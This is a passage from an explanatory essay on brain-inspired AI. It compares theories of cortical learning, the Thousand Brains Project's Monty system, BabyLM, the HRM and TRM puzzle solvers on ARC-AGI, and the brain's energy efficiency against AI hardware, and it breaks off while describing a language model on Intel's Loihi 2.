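O'Reilly's account of cortical learning also includes more than one rule. He accepts that some output neurons in the hippocampus and in layer 5 of the neocortex also learn by a second, faster rule. A strong electrical signal in the cell's outer branches opens a window of several seconds in which its synapses can change quickly. In his view, the cortex uses the slow rule to build general knowledge and the fast one to put that knowledge to immediate use. Someone copying his version of the cortical algorithm might therefore have to copy both rules.

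### The slice experiment

In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026), Jang, Flores and two colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the slow rule on brain tissue from mice 16 to 18 days old. They stimulated the incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses a second and injected a correspondingly weak or strong current into the receiving cell. Each cycle lasted 200 milliseconds, and the level of stimulation and current could change halfway through. After ten cycles, with 400-millisecond pauses between them, they tracked how strongly the cell responded to test pulses.

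In the table, a strength of 1 means no change. The predictions use 1 for low activity and 2 for high activity on both sides of the synapse. The Hebbian score is the average product of the two activities.

| First half, second half | O'Reilly's rule predicts | Simple Hebbian score | Strength after 30–35 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high | +3 | 2.5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 (12 cells) |
| High, low | −3 | 2.5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 (18 cells) |
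| Low, low | 0 | 1 | 1.12 ± 0.15 (12 cells) |
| High, high | 0 | 4 | 1.09 ± 0.08 (11 cells) |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence. Both conditions had the same total stimulation, yet rising activity strengthened the synapses and falling activity weakened them. The difference of 0.69 is nearly four times its standard error, and a rule that depends only on total activity can't explain it.

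The last row matters most for rejecting Hebbian learning, which predicts that steady high activity should strengthen the synapses most. Jang and colleagues found no significant change in that condition. But the difference between steady high activity and rising activity is 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.17, so the difference in the averages at that time might be due to chance. Repeating the experiment with more cells would reduce this uncertainty.

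Researchers can control the activity on both sides of a synapse in a brain slice, which is nearly impossible in a moving animal. This slice experiment showed that a synapse can respond to the order of activity within a fifth of a second. However, the slice came from the hippocampus, not the neocortex, and had no working loop through the thalamus. The experimenters imposed the pattern of activity that, according to the theory, a prediction and its outcome would produce. The slice did not generate a prediction or check one against an outcome.

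The team also couldn't fully control the receiving cells, which often fired less than intended, so it set the injected current rather than the firing rate. Activity on the two sides always rose or fell together, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only one side changes. It also didn't test the two enzymes. The experiment supports one component of O'Reilly's theory, but the claim that backpropagation occurs throughout the neocortex still depends on his other arguments.

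### Predictive coding: separate neurons for errors

Under predictive coding, the cortex also learns from failed predictions, but separate neurons signal the errors. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed an influential version in 1999, in which higher visual areas predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower areas send up only the errors. Engineers often reverse the direction of prediction, so that each layer predicts the next one, from input to output.

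For a chain with one neuron per layer, let *h*ₖ be the activity in layer *k*, and *w*ₖ the connection leading into it. Three equations describe the learning:

error: εₖ = *h*ₖ − *w*ₖ*h*ₖ₋₁

activity: *h*ₖ ← *h*ₖ + α(*w*ₖ₊₁εₖ₊₁ − εₖ)

connection: *w*ₖ ← *w*ₖ + ηεₖ*h*ₖ₋₁

The constants α and η set the step sizes. The network repeats the activity step until each neuron's activity settles at a balance between the prediction it receives and the error in the next layer, and then it changes the connections. Every step uses only signals from neighbouring layers, though in this basic form errors still travel back through a copy of the forward connection.

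Suppose the trainer holds the last neuron of the earlier chain at the right answer, 7. The middle neuron settles at 2.3, with an error of 0.3 there and 0.1 at the last neuron. The first and second connections change in the ratio 0.3 to 0.23, compared with 3 to 2 under backpropagation. If the trainer instead moves the last neuron only slightly towards 7, the ratio comes very close to 3 to 2.

*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) describes a 10-layer network trained with nudging on 1.28 million full-size photographs in 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% when the same network was trained with backpropagation. The largest image set used to train earlier predictive coding networks had 100,000 much smaller pictures.

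Deep networks have been harder to train, because errors tend to fade before they reach the early layers. Innocenti and colleagues trained networks with up to 128 layers by rescaling the connections, but only on simple pictures of digits and clothing. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (Seely and Gould, 2026) gives each layer a running total of its past errors, which also affects the layer's activity. On the same kind of pictures, this method did as well as backpropagation with up to 128 layers, even in networks with narrow layers, on which ordinary predictive coding does badly.

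Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, joined a short stack of layers into a loop. Signals can go round the loop many times, as if through a deep network, while errors cross at most four layers. They used this design to train a transformer on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and WikiText-103, about 100 million words from Wikipedia. The transformer did as well as a comparable looped network trained by a more conventional method. These were the largest language datasets anyone had used with predictive coding, but commercial language models train on at least ten thousand times as much text.

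Any local rule, including O'Reilly's, is also limited in how fast it can work. Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026), in *SpatialPC*, consider units that can signal only to near neighbours. In a line of a million units, an error at one end needs 999,999 steps to reach the other. If the same units form a cube with 100 along each side, an error can get from one corner to the opposite one in 297 steps. They prove that no local method can do fundamentally better in three dimensions. Long fibres provide shortcuts in the cortex, so the limit doesn't strictly apply there, but it shows why wiring matters as well as the learning rule.

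O'Reilly objects to predictive coding mainly on anatomical grounds. The theory requires separate cells and pathways for errors, and he sees no significant evidence of them in the densely interconnected cortex. Other neuroscientists disagree. Georg Keller and colleagues found neurons in the mouse visual cortex that respond when what the animal sees doesn't match how it is running. In 2023 O'Toole, Oyibo and Keller linked two genetically distinct types of cell to opposite kinds of mismatch. Some of these responses could be the change from prediction to outcome that O'Reilly expects, but the link between cell type and kind of mismatch is easier to explain if the cells specialise in errors.

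### Hawkins's rule: bind what occurs together

Hawkins's theory does without an error that travels through layers. Kawakami (2025), in *Finding Similar Objects and Active Inference for Surprise in Numenta Neocortex Model*, reconstructs the algorithm that Numenta proposed for a column. When a finger feels the rim of a mug, some cells in the column represent the rim and others represent its location. The column stores connections between the two groups:

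new connections = old connections OR connections between cells active now

"OR" means that a connection exists afterwards if it existed before or if both cells are active now. This is a very simple form of Hebbian learning, and a single touch can store a feature at a location.

This avoids the problem of distant errors by giving the rule an easier task. In Kawakami's version, the column assigns a random code to each new feature and keeps one code for the whole object while learning it. Something else must therefore distinguish rims from handles and determine that successive touches belong to the same mug. The Thousand Brains Project uses similar local binding in Monty.

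O'Reilly calls Hebbian learning "essentially a non-starter" as an account of how the cortex learns, because it learns what occurs together but cannot coordinate many layers to reduce an error. Hawkins could reply that a column that models whole objects by itself doesn't need many layers. To settle the matter, his side would have to show that columns can learn good features, and eventually abstract ideas, without error signals from later stages of processing.

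Hawkins rules out backpropagation in the brain, whereas O'Reilly thinks a brain without it couldn't be as capable as ours. The cortex probably doesn't run the exact algorithm engineers use, and both views allow for that, but they conflict over whether it runs an approximation. This affects what "copying the cortical algorithm" would involve. Hawkins's view implies that engineers have been using the wrong learning rule, while O'Reilly's implies that they already have a good version of the brain's rule and would gain more from copying its wiring and the way it generates predictions.

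### Observations that would separate them

The theories make different predictions about experiments that neuroscientists could do in the neocortex:

| Experiment | O'Reilly's rule | Predictive coding | Local binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both sides of a synapse steadily active | No lasting change | Change only if the receiving side signals an error | The synapse strengthens |
| Record from neurons when a prediction fails | The same cells represent the prediction, then the outcome | Separate cells signal the mismatch | Learning needs no such cells |
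| Block layer 5 bursts to the pulvinar during learning | Learning to predict gets much worse | Learning can continue through links between cortical areas | Learning can continue if feature and location signals survive |

The last experiment needs careful timing, because silencing the pulvinar altogether could impair an animal's learning just by impairing its vision. A better test would block only the bursts that carry the outcome, and compare the results with those from blocking activity for the same length of time at another point in the cycle.

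Researchers could also vary the delay before an error arrives. *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) reports simulations in which a synapse learned correctly only if its input and the error signal overlapped in time. With a steady input lasting 50 milliseconds, a 25-millisecond delay would roughly halve learning, and a 50-millisecond delay would stop it. Reliable learning also required synapses to change over periods 10 to 100 times longer than the input, or 0.5 to 5 seconds in this example. If slow cortical learning depends on events that far apart, a rule that compares the two halves of a 200-millisecond cycle can't fully explain it.

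Repeating the slice experiment in visual, motor and frontal cortex would test O'Reilly's rule and cortical uniformity together. Finding the same four results in all three regions would support both. If steady activity strengthened synapses in one region but not in another, a difference in settings might explain it, but researchers would have to identify the setting and predict the effect of changing it.

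## Does copying the cortex reduce the data and computation needed to learn?

Neuroscientists haven't settled which learning rule the cortex uses, but engineers can still test whether a machine built on one theory of the cortex needs less data and computation to learn. The most developed example is Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's system, which stores what it senses by simple local binding. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the plan for Monty, and *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm and colleagues, 2025) measures how well it works.

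### How Monty learns a mug

Monty's sensor module receives an image of a small patch of the mug from a camera that records depth and colour. It reduces the patch to a short message giving the location and colour of the central point and the directions in which the surface faces and curves there.

The message goes to a learning module, Monty's version of a cortical column. When the module first senses a mug, it opens an empty three-dimensional reference frame and stores points in it. Storing a point changes nothing else in memory. During training, the experimenters give Monty the object's identity and rotation, so the module can add points from each new view to the same frame.

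At test time Monty has to infer both the object and its rotation. It keeps a list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a rotation, a location on that object and a score for the evidence so far. The list starts out long because a smooth curved patch could belong to many places on many objects. But each candidate place limits the possible rotations. If a patch faces forwards in the map and the sensor finds it facing left, the object must have turned. Monty calculates the rotation from this difference, so it can recognise a mug at an angle it has never seen.

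The sensor then moves, and Monty updates the location in every hypothesis:

new location = old location + *R*⁻¹ × movement

Here *R* is the mug's hypothesised rotation, and *R*⁻¹ undoes it. Suppose the map has a handle on the mug's right, and the sensor moves 6 centimetres to the right from the middle of the front. If the mug is upright, the sensor should now be on the handle. If the mug is upside down, the same movement goes 6 centimetres to the left on the map, where there is no handle. Finding a handle therefore adds evidence for the upright hypothesis and removes it from the upside-down one. A colour that doesn't match the map never removes evidence, because the designers wanted Monty to rely on shape, as people mostly do.

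Monty stops when the evidence for one hypothesis is sufficiently stronger than for any other. If several rotations of the same object stay about equally well supported for long enough, Monty classifies the object as looking the same in all of them, like a plain bowl spun on a table.

Monty can also choose where to look. If a mug and a soup tin are the leading candidates, it lines up the two maps and finds the point on the mug furthest from anything on the tin, which will be on the handle. In the simulator, the sensor can jump straight there. With a sensor that follows surfaces like a finger, choosing points this way raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and reduced the typical number of steps from 30 to 28. The gain was small because following edges and curves already worked well.

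Several modules can share their hypotheses by voting. Each vote accounts for the distance between the sensors, so two modules support each other only if their locations fit on one mug in one position. Leadholm and colleagues found that adding modules greatly reduced the number of steps and left accuracy about the same.

### Results on 77 household objects

The main tests used simulated versions of 77 household objects, including tools, food packages and several similar cups. Monty learned each object from 14 angles, which makes 1,078 views in all. The experimenters then made recognition harder in stages:

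| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Rotations from training, with noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, with noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, with noise, and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The result in the last row is impressive because several of the objects are hard to tell apart without their colours and labels. Guessing would be right 1.3% of the time.

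Leadholm and colleagues tested how little data Monty needs by varying the number of training views and comparing its accuracy with that of vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. They stopped Monty from moving around the objects so that both systems were trained on the same views. After one view of each object, Monty was about 50% accurate at identifying the objects from new angles. A transformer that started from random weights was about 30% accurate after 75 passes through the training pictures. After a single pass, which is all Monty had, the transformer's accuracy was close to chance. With eight views of each object, Monty's accuracy reached 88%.

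Another transformer, already trained on 14 million photographs, matched Monty at naming objects but was much worse at judging their rotation, which its earlier training hadn't covered.

Monty also learned all 77 objects one at a time, without seeing earlier ones again, with only a slight drop in accuracy. The pretrained transformer largely forgot old objects as it learned new ones, because training on each new object changed weights it needed to recognize the earlier ones. Engineers often reduce this problem by mixing old examples into the new training, but this test didn't allow that. Leadholm and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that an animal learning about fruit doesn't see every kind side by side.

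Monty has an advantage here partly because it gives every new object a separate map, and a label identifies which map to use during training. The team replies that Monty stored about 4 million numbers after learning everything, compared with the transformer's 86 million, and that a 2021 model with similar reference frames resisted forgetting with a fixed amount of memory.

### Where the factor of 528 million comes from

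In *Major Milestone Alert*, the Thousand Brains Project advertised Monty as "eight orders of magnitude more efficient" than vision transformers. This claim refers to training, for which Leadholm and colleagues calculated that Monty needed about 528 million times fewer FLOPs than the pretrained transformer.

They counted Monty's operations with a program that tracked them as they ran, but estimated the transformer's with a standard rule:

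training FLOPs = 3 × FLOPs to process one image × number of images × number of passes

The early training on photographs used 14 million images and 90 passes, or 1.26 billion image presentations. Learning the household objects added 1,078 images and 25 passes, or 26,950 presentations. More than 99.99% of the transformer's computation therefore came from the photographs, which cover over 21,000 categories and prepare the network for many other tasks. If we count only the training on household objects, the ratio falls from 528 million to about 11,000.

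The transformer needed the photographs to match Monty, so the comparison should include at least some of the computation used to train on them. But that training only has to be done once. If a thousand teams adapted the same network to a thousand different tasks of this size and divided the computation for that training equally among them, each team's total would be about 540,000 times Monty's.

The transformer that started from scratch gives a cleaner comparison. The paper prints its ratio as "34,0000", which could mean 34,000 or 340,000, but the number of presentations points to 34,000. This network needed 1,078 × 75 = 80,850 presentations, about 15,600 times fewer than the photographs required, and 528 million divided by 15,600 is about 34,000.

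A factor of 34,000 is still very large, especially since Monty was also more accurate with few views. Most of it comes from storing observations instead of gradually adjusting millions of weights. A program that simply saved every training picture and compared new pictures with them would also need almost no computation for training and wouldn't forget. Such methods are decades old and weren't based on the cortex. Monty adds a way of storing objects that still works when they turn.

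That ability depends on knowledge that Monty's designers built in: three-dimensional space, the mathematics of rotation and a method for finding which way a surface faces. The transformer had to learn all of this from 1,078 pictures. The team also gave it no augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of each picture, so that both systems would receive the same data. Vision transformers are known to need more data than convolutional networks, an older design built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related.

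This supports George's argument that good assumptions make learning fast, but it doesn't show that engineers had to get those assumptions from the brain. Leadholm and colleagues compare Monty's list of hypotheses to a particle filter, which robots use to find their position on a map. The published comparison includes only transformers. A better test of the brain's contribution would compare Monty with a conventional program that also had depth data and built-in geometry.

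### What becomes harder outside the simulator

Each of the 77 objects appeared alone and still. The camera gave exact depth, and during training the experimenters supplied each object's name and rotation. They added the noise in the table to locations and surface directions that Monty had already calculated from clean images.

Noise in the camera itself is more damaging. The Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments* reports that, as of mid-2025, Monty normally identified ten easily distinguished objects 100% of the time with the finger-like sensor. A random error of about a millimetre in the raw depth image reduced this to 64%. The team traced the problem to the sensor module, whose estimate of which way a surface faced could be wrong by more than 70 degrees. Better processing might fix this without changing the learning module.

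In another test, Monty learned 12 objects from scans and then had to recognise them in pictures from an iPad with a depth camera. Each condition had only 48 pictures:

| iPad pictures | Correct object |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 72.9% |
| Dim light | 35.4% |
| Bright light | 43.8% |
| A hand covering part of the object | 39.6% |
| Another object beside it | 43.8% |

Monty is designed to move its sensor around an object, which it couldn't do with these pictures. Even so, a hand and a second object are common sights in a kitchen, and a general learning system would have to cope with them.

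Without labels, Monty must determine whether it has sensed an object before. On ten distinct objects, it was right 88.9% of the time after the first pass, or 70% with noise. The scoring was lenient, since a map that merged a tin of tomatoes with a tin of peaches would count as correct for both. In a harder test, the experimenters replaced one object with another without clearing Monty's hypotheses. Monty then identified the new object correctly 12% of the time with the eye-like sensor and 6% with the finger-like one, about the rate expected from guessing among ten objects. The team had expected this, since Monty didn't yet have a good way to generate new hypotheses mid-task. The Thousand Brains Project's later review of its work includes a method for doing so.

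A more basic problem is that the computation Monty needs for each step of recognition grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows, because every object adds hypotheses to check. With 77 objects, Monty used no more computation than a transformer of similar accuracy. With 21,000, the number of categories in the photographs, each step would take about 270 times as much computation unless the designers changed the method. A transformer would need only a slightly larger final layer to name 21,000 kinds of object instead of 77. Leadholm and colleagues expect to reduce Monty's computation by merging similar maps and building objects from shared parts, so that it could store one handle for many mugs.

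### What the team has added since

Handling parts that objects share has been a main aim of the work since the 2025 paper. The Thousand Brains Project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects* describes first tests that use logos on mugs and similar objects. Monty learns the logo and the mug separately, then has to recognise the combination. The project plans later tests with dinner tables that have different arrangements of plates and cutlery, and eventually with parts that Monty has never seen separately, such as a bird's wing.

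Researchers use Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, to test learning from one or a few examples. The Thousand Brains Project's *Evaluate on Omniglot Dataset* calls Monty's ability to generalise on it "not great". Monty stores each letter as one rigid object, but two people can write the same letter with quite different shapes. The team expects better results from storing the strokes separately, along with their arrangement.

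There is already good evidence that representing characters as strokes helps a program learn from few examples. In 2015 Brenden Lake and others published a program that represented each Omniglot character as a sequence of pen strokes. After seeing one example of a new character, it picked out another example of the same character from 20 possibilities with an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people. The program used Bayesian statistics and was not modelled on cortical circuits.

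To handle moving objects, the Thousand Brains Project proposes giving every learning module a second reference frame that stores changes instead of fixed features. This frame would also need a sense of timing. As of March 2026, the team had implemented only the frame for static objects.

In January 2026, the Thousand Brains Project was still deciding whether to publish a paper on objects made of parts or spend the time on further development, according to its *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models*. The best measurements of Monty's efficiency are therefore still the 2025 results, which cover the part of the theory that deals with rigid shapes.

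The Thousand Brains Project's *A Thousand Brains on a Thousand Chips* (2026) presents an outside project, a master's thesis from ETH Zurich, that looked at what a much larger version of Monty would require. The thesis studied a variant with more detailed neurons. Graphics chips, which made large neural networks practical, suit this variant poorly because they work best when they can load a set of weights once and use it on many inputs. In this system, each module has its own memory and input, and must finish one step before starting the next. The processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so the FLOP count only partly reflects how long the system takes to run.

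The thesis estimates that one ordinary server could run up to 2,500 modules, roughly the number of columns in a cat's cortex. A system the size of a human cortex, which it puts at 200,000 columns, would need about 600 terabytes of memory, or 3 gigabytes per module. A data centre could provide that, but no existing computer with that much memory would fit inside a robot. Hawkins was right that engineers can keep adding columns, but each one adds memory that must be stored and read. A forum member suggested keeping inactive modules on disk, since most cortical columns seem to be idle most of the time. The thesis didn't test whether a larger system would be more capable.

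### An earlier success with distorted letters

Before Monty, another cortical design had also needed less data than neural networks. In 2017 George and his colleagues at Vicarious published results from the Recursive Cortical Network, the vision model that represents shapes and surfaces separately and uses feedback about hidden edges. They tested it on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites showed to keep out automated programs. The model solved 66.6% of those from Google's reCAPTCHA. Website owners would normally consider such a test broken once a program could pass it 1% of the time.

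The cortical model learned from a handful of clean examples of each letter. A leading neural network for the same task needed about 50,000 times as many training images, all of them real CAPTCHAs, and did much worse if the letters were spaced slightly further apart. At reading text in photographs of ordinary scenes, the cortical model beat the best neural network of the time with about 1/300 of the data.

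Nobody turned this lead into a general vision system. Letters suited the model because they have clean outlines and their surfaces hardly matter, but animals and crowded streets suit it less well. Neural networks also improved quickly as companies collected more images, and for most customers more images cost less than a new design. Learning from less data matters most when data is scarce, as it can be for a robot in an unfamiliar house or a doctor treating a rare disease.

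### The words a child hears

The most familiar argument for copying the brain is that children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) uses an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta's Llama 3, a language model from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times what a 12-year-old has heard.

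Part of the gap exists because language models learn things that 12-year-olds don't, such as how to discuss contract law in several languages. To make a fairer comparison, Warstadt and colleagues started the BabyLM Challenge, which asks researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. Much of the text is speech to children, dialogue and children's books. The tests focus on grammar and basic understanding, which children acquire from that much language.

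*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning models in the first challenge outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. The winners were modified transformers trained with backpropagation. Many teams tried to imitate how children learn by giving the model easy text before hard text, but this mostly failed to help. For grammar, then, much of the apparent need for data came from how developers usually train transformers, and researchers reduced that need without copying the cortex.

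They did so partly by using more computation. Most teams went over the same small collection of text many times, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong relationship between a model's training FLOPs and its average score. The best entry that year learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, so it could learn from each sentence in two ways. A child can't replay every conversation dozens of times, though people seem to replay some experiences during sleep.

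Children also take in data through their eyes. A typical four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received over 100 trillion bytes through vision alone. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens come to about 60 trillion bytes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used this kind of calculation to argue that children don't really learn from less data than language models do. But much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and children blind from birth also learn to talk, so vision can't explain most of the difference in how much language children and models need. In the second BabyLM Challenge, no team that trained on images and text together beat the organisers' own baseline models.

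The BabyLM challenge leaves the larger gap between people and models unexplained. People learn much more than grammar from their few million words, and can go on to master a job from a manual and some practice. None of the small BabyLM models could do that. People remain good evidence that a far more data-efficient general learner is possible, but their example doesn't show which of the brain's features are responsible. Part of the answer may be what evolution built into the brain before birth.

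### A brain-inspired puzzle solver

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a small company, seemed to have found some of those features. Its *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), or HRM, had only 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 examples per task. It solved hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes, and it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, ahead of some much larger language models. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

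The designers based HRM on the idea that higher brain areas work more slowly than lower ones and guide them. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) sets out the resulting loop. A low-level module with state *L* updates at every step, and a high-level module with state *H* updates once per cycle:

every step: *L* ← *F*ₗ(*L*, *H*, puzzle)

at the end of each cycle: *H* ← *F*ₕ(*H*, *L*)

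In a maze, the slow module might choose a general direction while the fast one works out the turns, although the design doesn't force them to divide the work this way. After several cycles, an output layer converts the final state into an answer. HRM could then start another attempt from that state.

The designers also used only the last steps of the loop to adjust the weights. They considered it biologically implausible to send errors back through every step. As further evidence that the model resembles the brain, they reported that activity in the trained high-level module varied in more independent ways than activity in the low-level one, as it does in higher areas of the mouse cortex compared with lower areas.

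The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined the model in *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The model scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles, which is still very good for its size. But an ordinary transformer of about the same size, put in place of the two modules, came within about five percentage points of the original without any special tuning. Repeated attempts mattered much more, as a single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points compared with none.

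The figure of 1,000 examples also leaves out the altered versions used in training. HRM's developers rotated, reflected and recoloured every ARC puzzle to make up to 1,000 versions of each, so the model could train on nearly a million. These changes assume, for example, that a puzzle's rule usually still holds after a rotation. As with Monty's geometry, people supplied knowledge that the system would otherwise have needed data to learn.

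HRM's training set also included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not their final answers. When the ARC Prize team trained the model on those examples alone, it scored 31%, compared with 41% when it trained on the other puzzles as well. Most of its success therefore came from training on examples from the puzzles it was tested on. A person can solve a new ARC puzzle just by looking at its examples, whereas HRM needs further training first.

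The Thousand Brains Project had a different objection. A reply on its behalf in the forum thread *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP?* notes that HRM has no reference frames and still uses deep learning. HRM and the project's own system are both presented as copying the cortex, but they have almost nothing in common. In Hawkins's theory, a higher level represents an object made of lower-level parts, such as a bicycle made of wheels and a frame, while HRM's higher level just runs more slowly.

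### Smaller models without the biology

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, went further in *Less is more*. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, uses one small network with two layers in place of HRM's two modules. It has about 7 million weights, a quarter of HRM's number, and she dropped the biological arguments altogether. It still did better:

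| Test | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| Hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Hard mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |

She also put some of HRM's features back to see what they contributed. Using two separate networks lowered the Sudoku score from 87.4% to 82.4%. Replacing backpropagation through a full round of the loop with HRM's shortcut for learning, which its designers had justified partly by biology, lowered the score from 87.4% to 56.5%.

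Engineers used looping long before HRM, and any program that improves a draft in stages does something similar, though looping might still count as an idea from the brain, since cortical areas send signals back and forth. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) traced most of the gains on ARC to repeated use of the same layers and to the transformer's ordinary non-linear parts. Its model reached 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 by adding a simple operation that mixes neighbouring positions and limiting how far errors travel back.

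The small models also have less general ability than you would expect from their scores. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM's accuracy fell to zero when the code that identifies each puzzle was replaced with a blank or random one, even though the model still received the grid. Combining answers from 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added about 11 points to TRM's score, and most of its accuracy came from the first recursive step.

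In January 2026 Zirui Ren and Ziming Liu reported that HRM could solve a very hard Sudoku but fail on one with a single empty square, which a system that reasoned step by step would solve easily. They concluded that HRM was in effect guessing at a complete solution and sometimes settling on a wrong one. They raised its score on hard Sudoku from 54.5% to 96.9% by giving it more varied training and more chances to guess.

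Researchers have continued to simplify and explain these models. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (October 2026) studies HRM, TRM and the Universal Reasoning Model as versions of the same basic operation. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026) cites more than ten related designs and analyses, several of which describe the loop in terms of attractors, contraction maps or diffusion. These ideas come from mathematics and machine learning, and researchers discussing these models now rarely mention the cortex. Large language models have scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1 than any of these small models, though with vastly more data and computation.

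Ideas from biology helped HRM's designers find a small system that worked, and others then improved it by removing the parts based on those ideas. Nobody has published a similar test of Monty. Researchers could keep its depth camera, geometry and stored points, replace the separate voting columns with one conventional matching program, and measure how many views and FLOPs the new version needed. If it needed as few as Monty, the savings would come from the geometry, which engineers could use without the rest of Hawkins's theory.

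## Does copying the brain save energy?

Monty's low FLOP counts don't measure how much electricity it would use. People who want brain-like AI often compare the brain's 20 watts with the hundreds of megawatts that data centres draw. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) puts the brain's advantage in lifelong learning at "orders of magnitude" and looks for the biological principles behind it.

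### Twenty watts against a data centre

A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as 5 million brains, but it does the work of many people. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. At that rate, the data centre would answer about 400 million prompts an hour. A brain uses that much energy per prompt in 43 seconds, and few people could write a useful answer to a stranger's question in that time.

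Longer tasks give a similar result. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a language model would use almost 40 watt-hours to answer a question about a text of 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel. Someone reading the text at 250 words a minute would need five hours, and their brain would use 100 watt-hours. An AI agent that works on software for hours uses far more energy than a single prompt does, and these estimates are more than a year old. Still, the estimates put the energy use of the machine and the brain within a small factor of each other on tasks that both can do.

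The brain's energy advantage is much clearer in training. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours between birth and the age of 20. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model for about 31 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to roughly 22,000 megawatt-hours, more than 6,000 times as much. But a company can copy a trained model instead of training each one from scratch, as people must be. If the copies did the work of 6,000 people, the training energy per worker would be about the same as for a person.

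The 20-watt figure also depends on both the brain's algorithm and the material that runs it. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, though 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ were also plausible. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 700 watts. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a machine using H100s to run an algorithm as good as the brain's would draw 35 times the brain's power because of its chips. The low estimate gives 7 watts, and the high one 70 kilowatts.

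### Where the brain's economy comes from

Riaz's *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* describes two of the main reasons brains use so little energy. Neurons use energy where there is something to signal, and a synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it. An ordinary computer keeps its memory and processor apart, so it has to move data between them. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck.

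In 2014 the engineer Mark Horowitz published estimates of what different operations cost on a chip of an older generation. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule:

| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit whole numbers | 0.03 |
| Multiply and add 8-bit whole numbers | 0.23 |
| Multiply and add 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.5 |
| Fetch 64 bits from main memory | 1,300–2,600 |

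A single fetch from memory uses about as much energy as a thousand 16-bit calculations. Newer chips use less energy, but moving data still takes much more than arithmetic.

Brains have to limit their signalling because each signal takes a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex's energy supply may allow fewer than 1% of its neurons to be highly active at once. Long connections also use energy. Wack argues that having fewer ion channels frees energy for wiring between distant regions of the human brain. Exchanging data between thousands of chips creates a similar problem in large AI systems.

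Synapses also store values at low precision. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and others estimated that synapses in the rat hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, so each can store about 4.7 bits. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor's clock ticks more than a billion times a second.

Slowness saves less than it might seem to. The energy a chip needs to switch a circuit is roughly

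energy per switch ∝ capacitance × voltage²

Running the clock at half speed halves the power but doubles the time, so the energy for the whole task stays the same. But a slower circuit can also run at a lower voltage, which does save energy. Cutting the voltage by 30% roughly halves the energy of each switch. A brain makes up for its slow parts with 86 billion neurons working in parallel.

Software can copy only part of this:

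| Feature of the brain | What an algorithm can copy | What requires suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse firing | Leaving most units at zero | Using almost no energy for the zeros |
| Memory beside computation | Using each fetched number many times | Storing each weight where the chip uses it |
| Low precision | Tolerating rough numbers | Circuits for small numbers, which AI chips now have |
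| Slow signals | Dividing work into many parallel parts | Running at a lower voltage |

### A language model on Intel's Loihi 2

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's physical arrangement. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 cores, each with its own memory, and a core sends a message only if its value isn't zero. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to run on the chip. The model has a running memory in place of attention. Each of its main weights can take only three values, one of them zero, so the chip can mostly add instead of multiplying.

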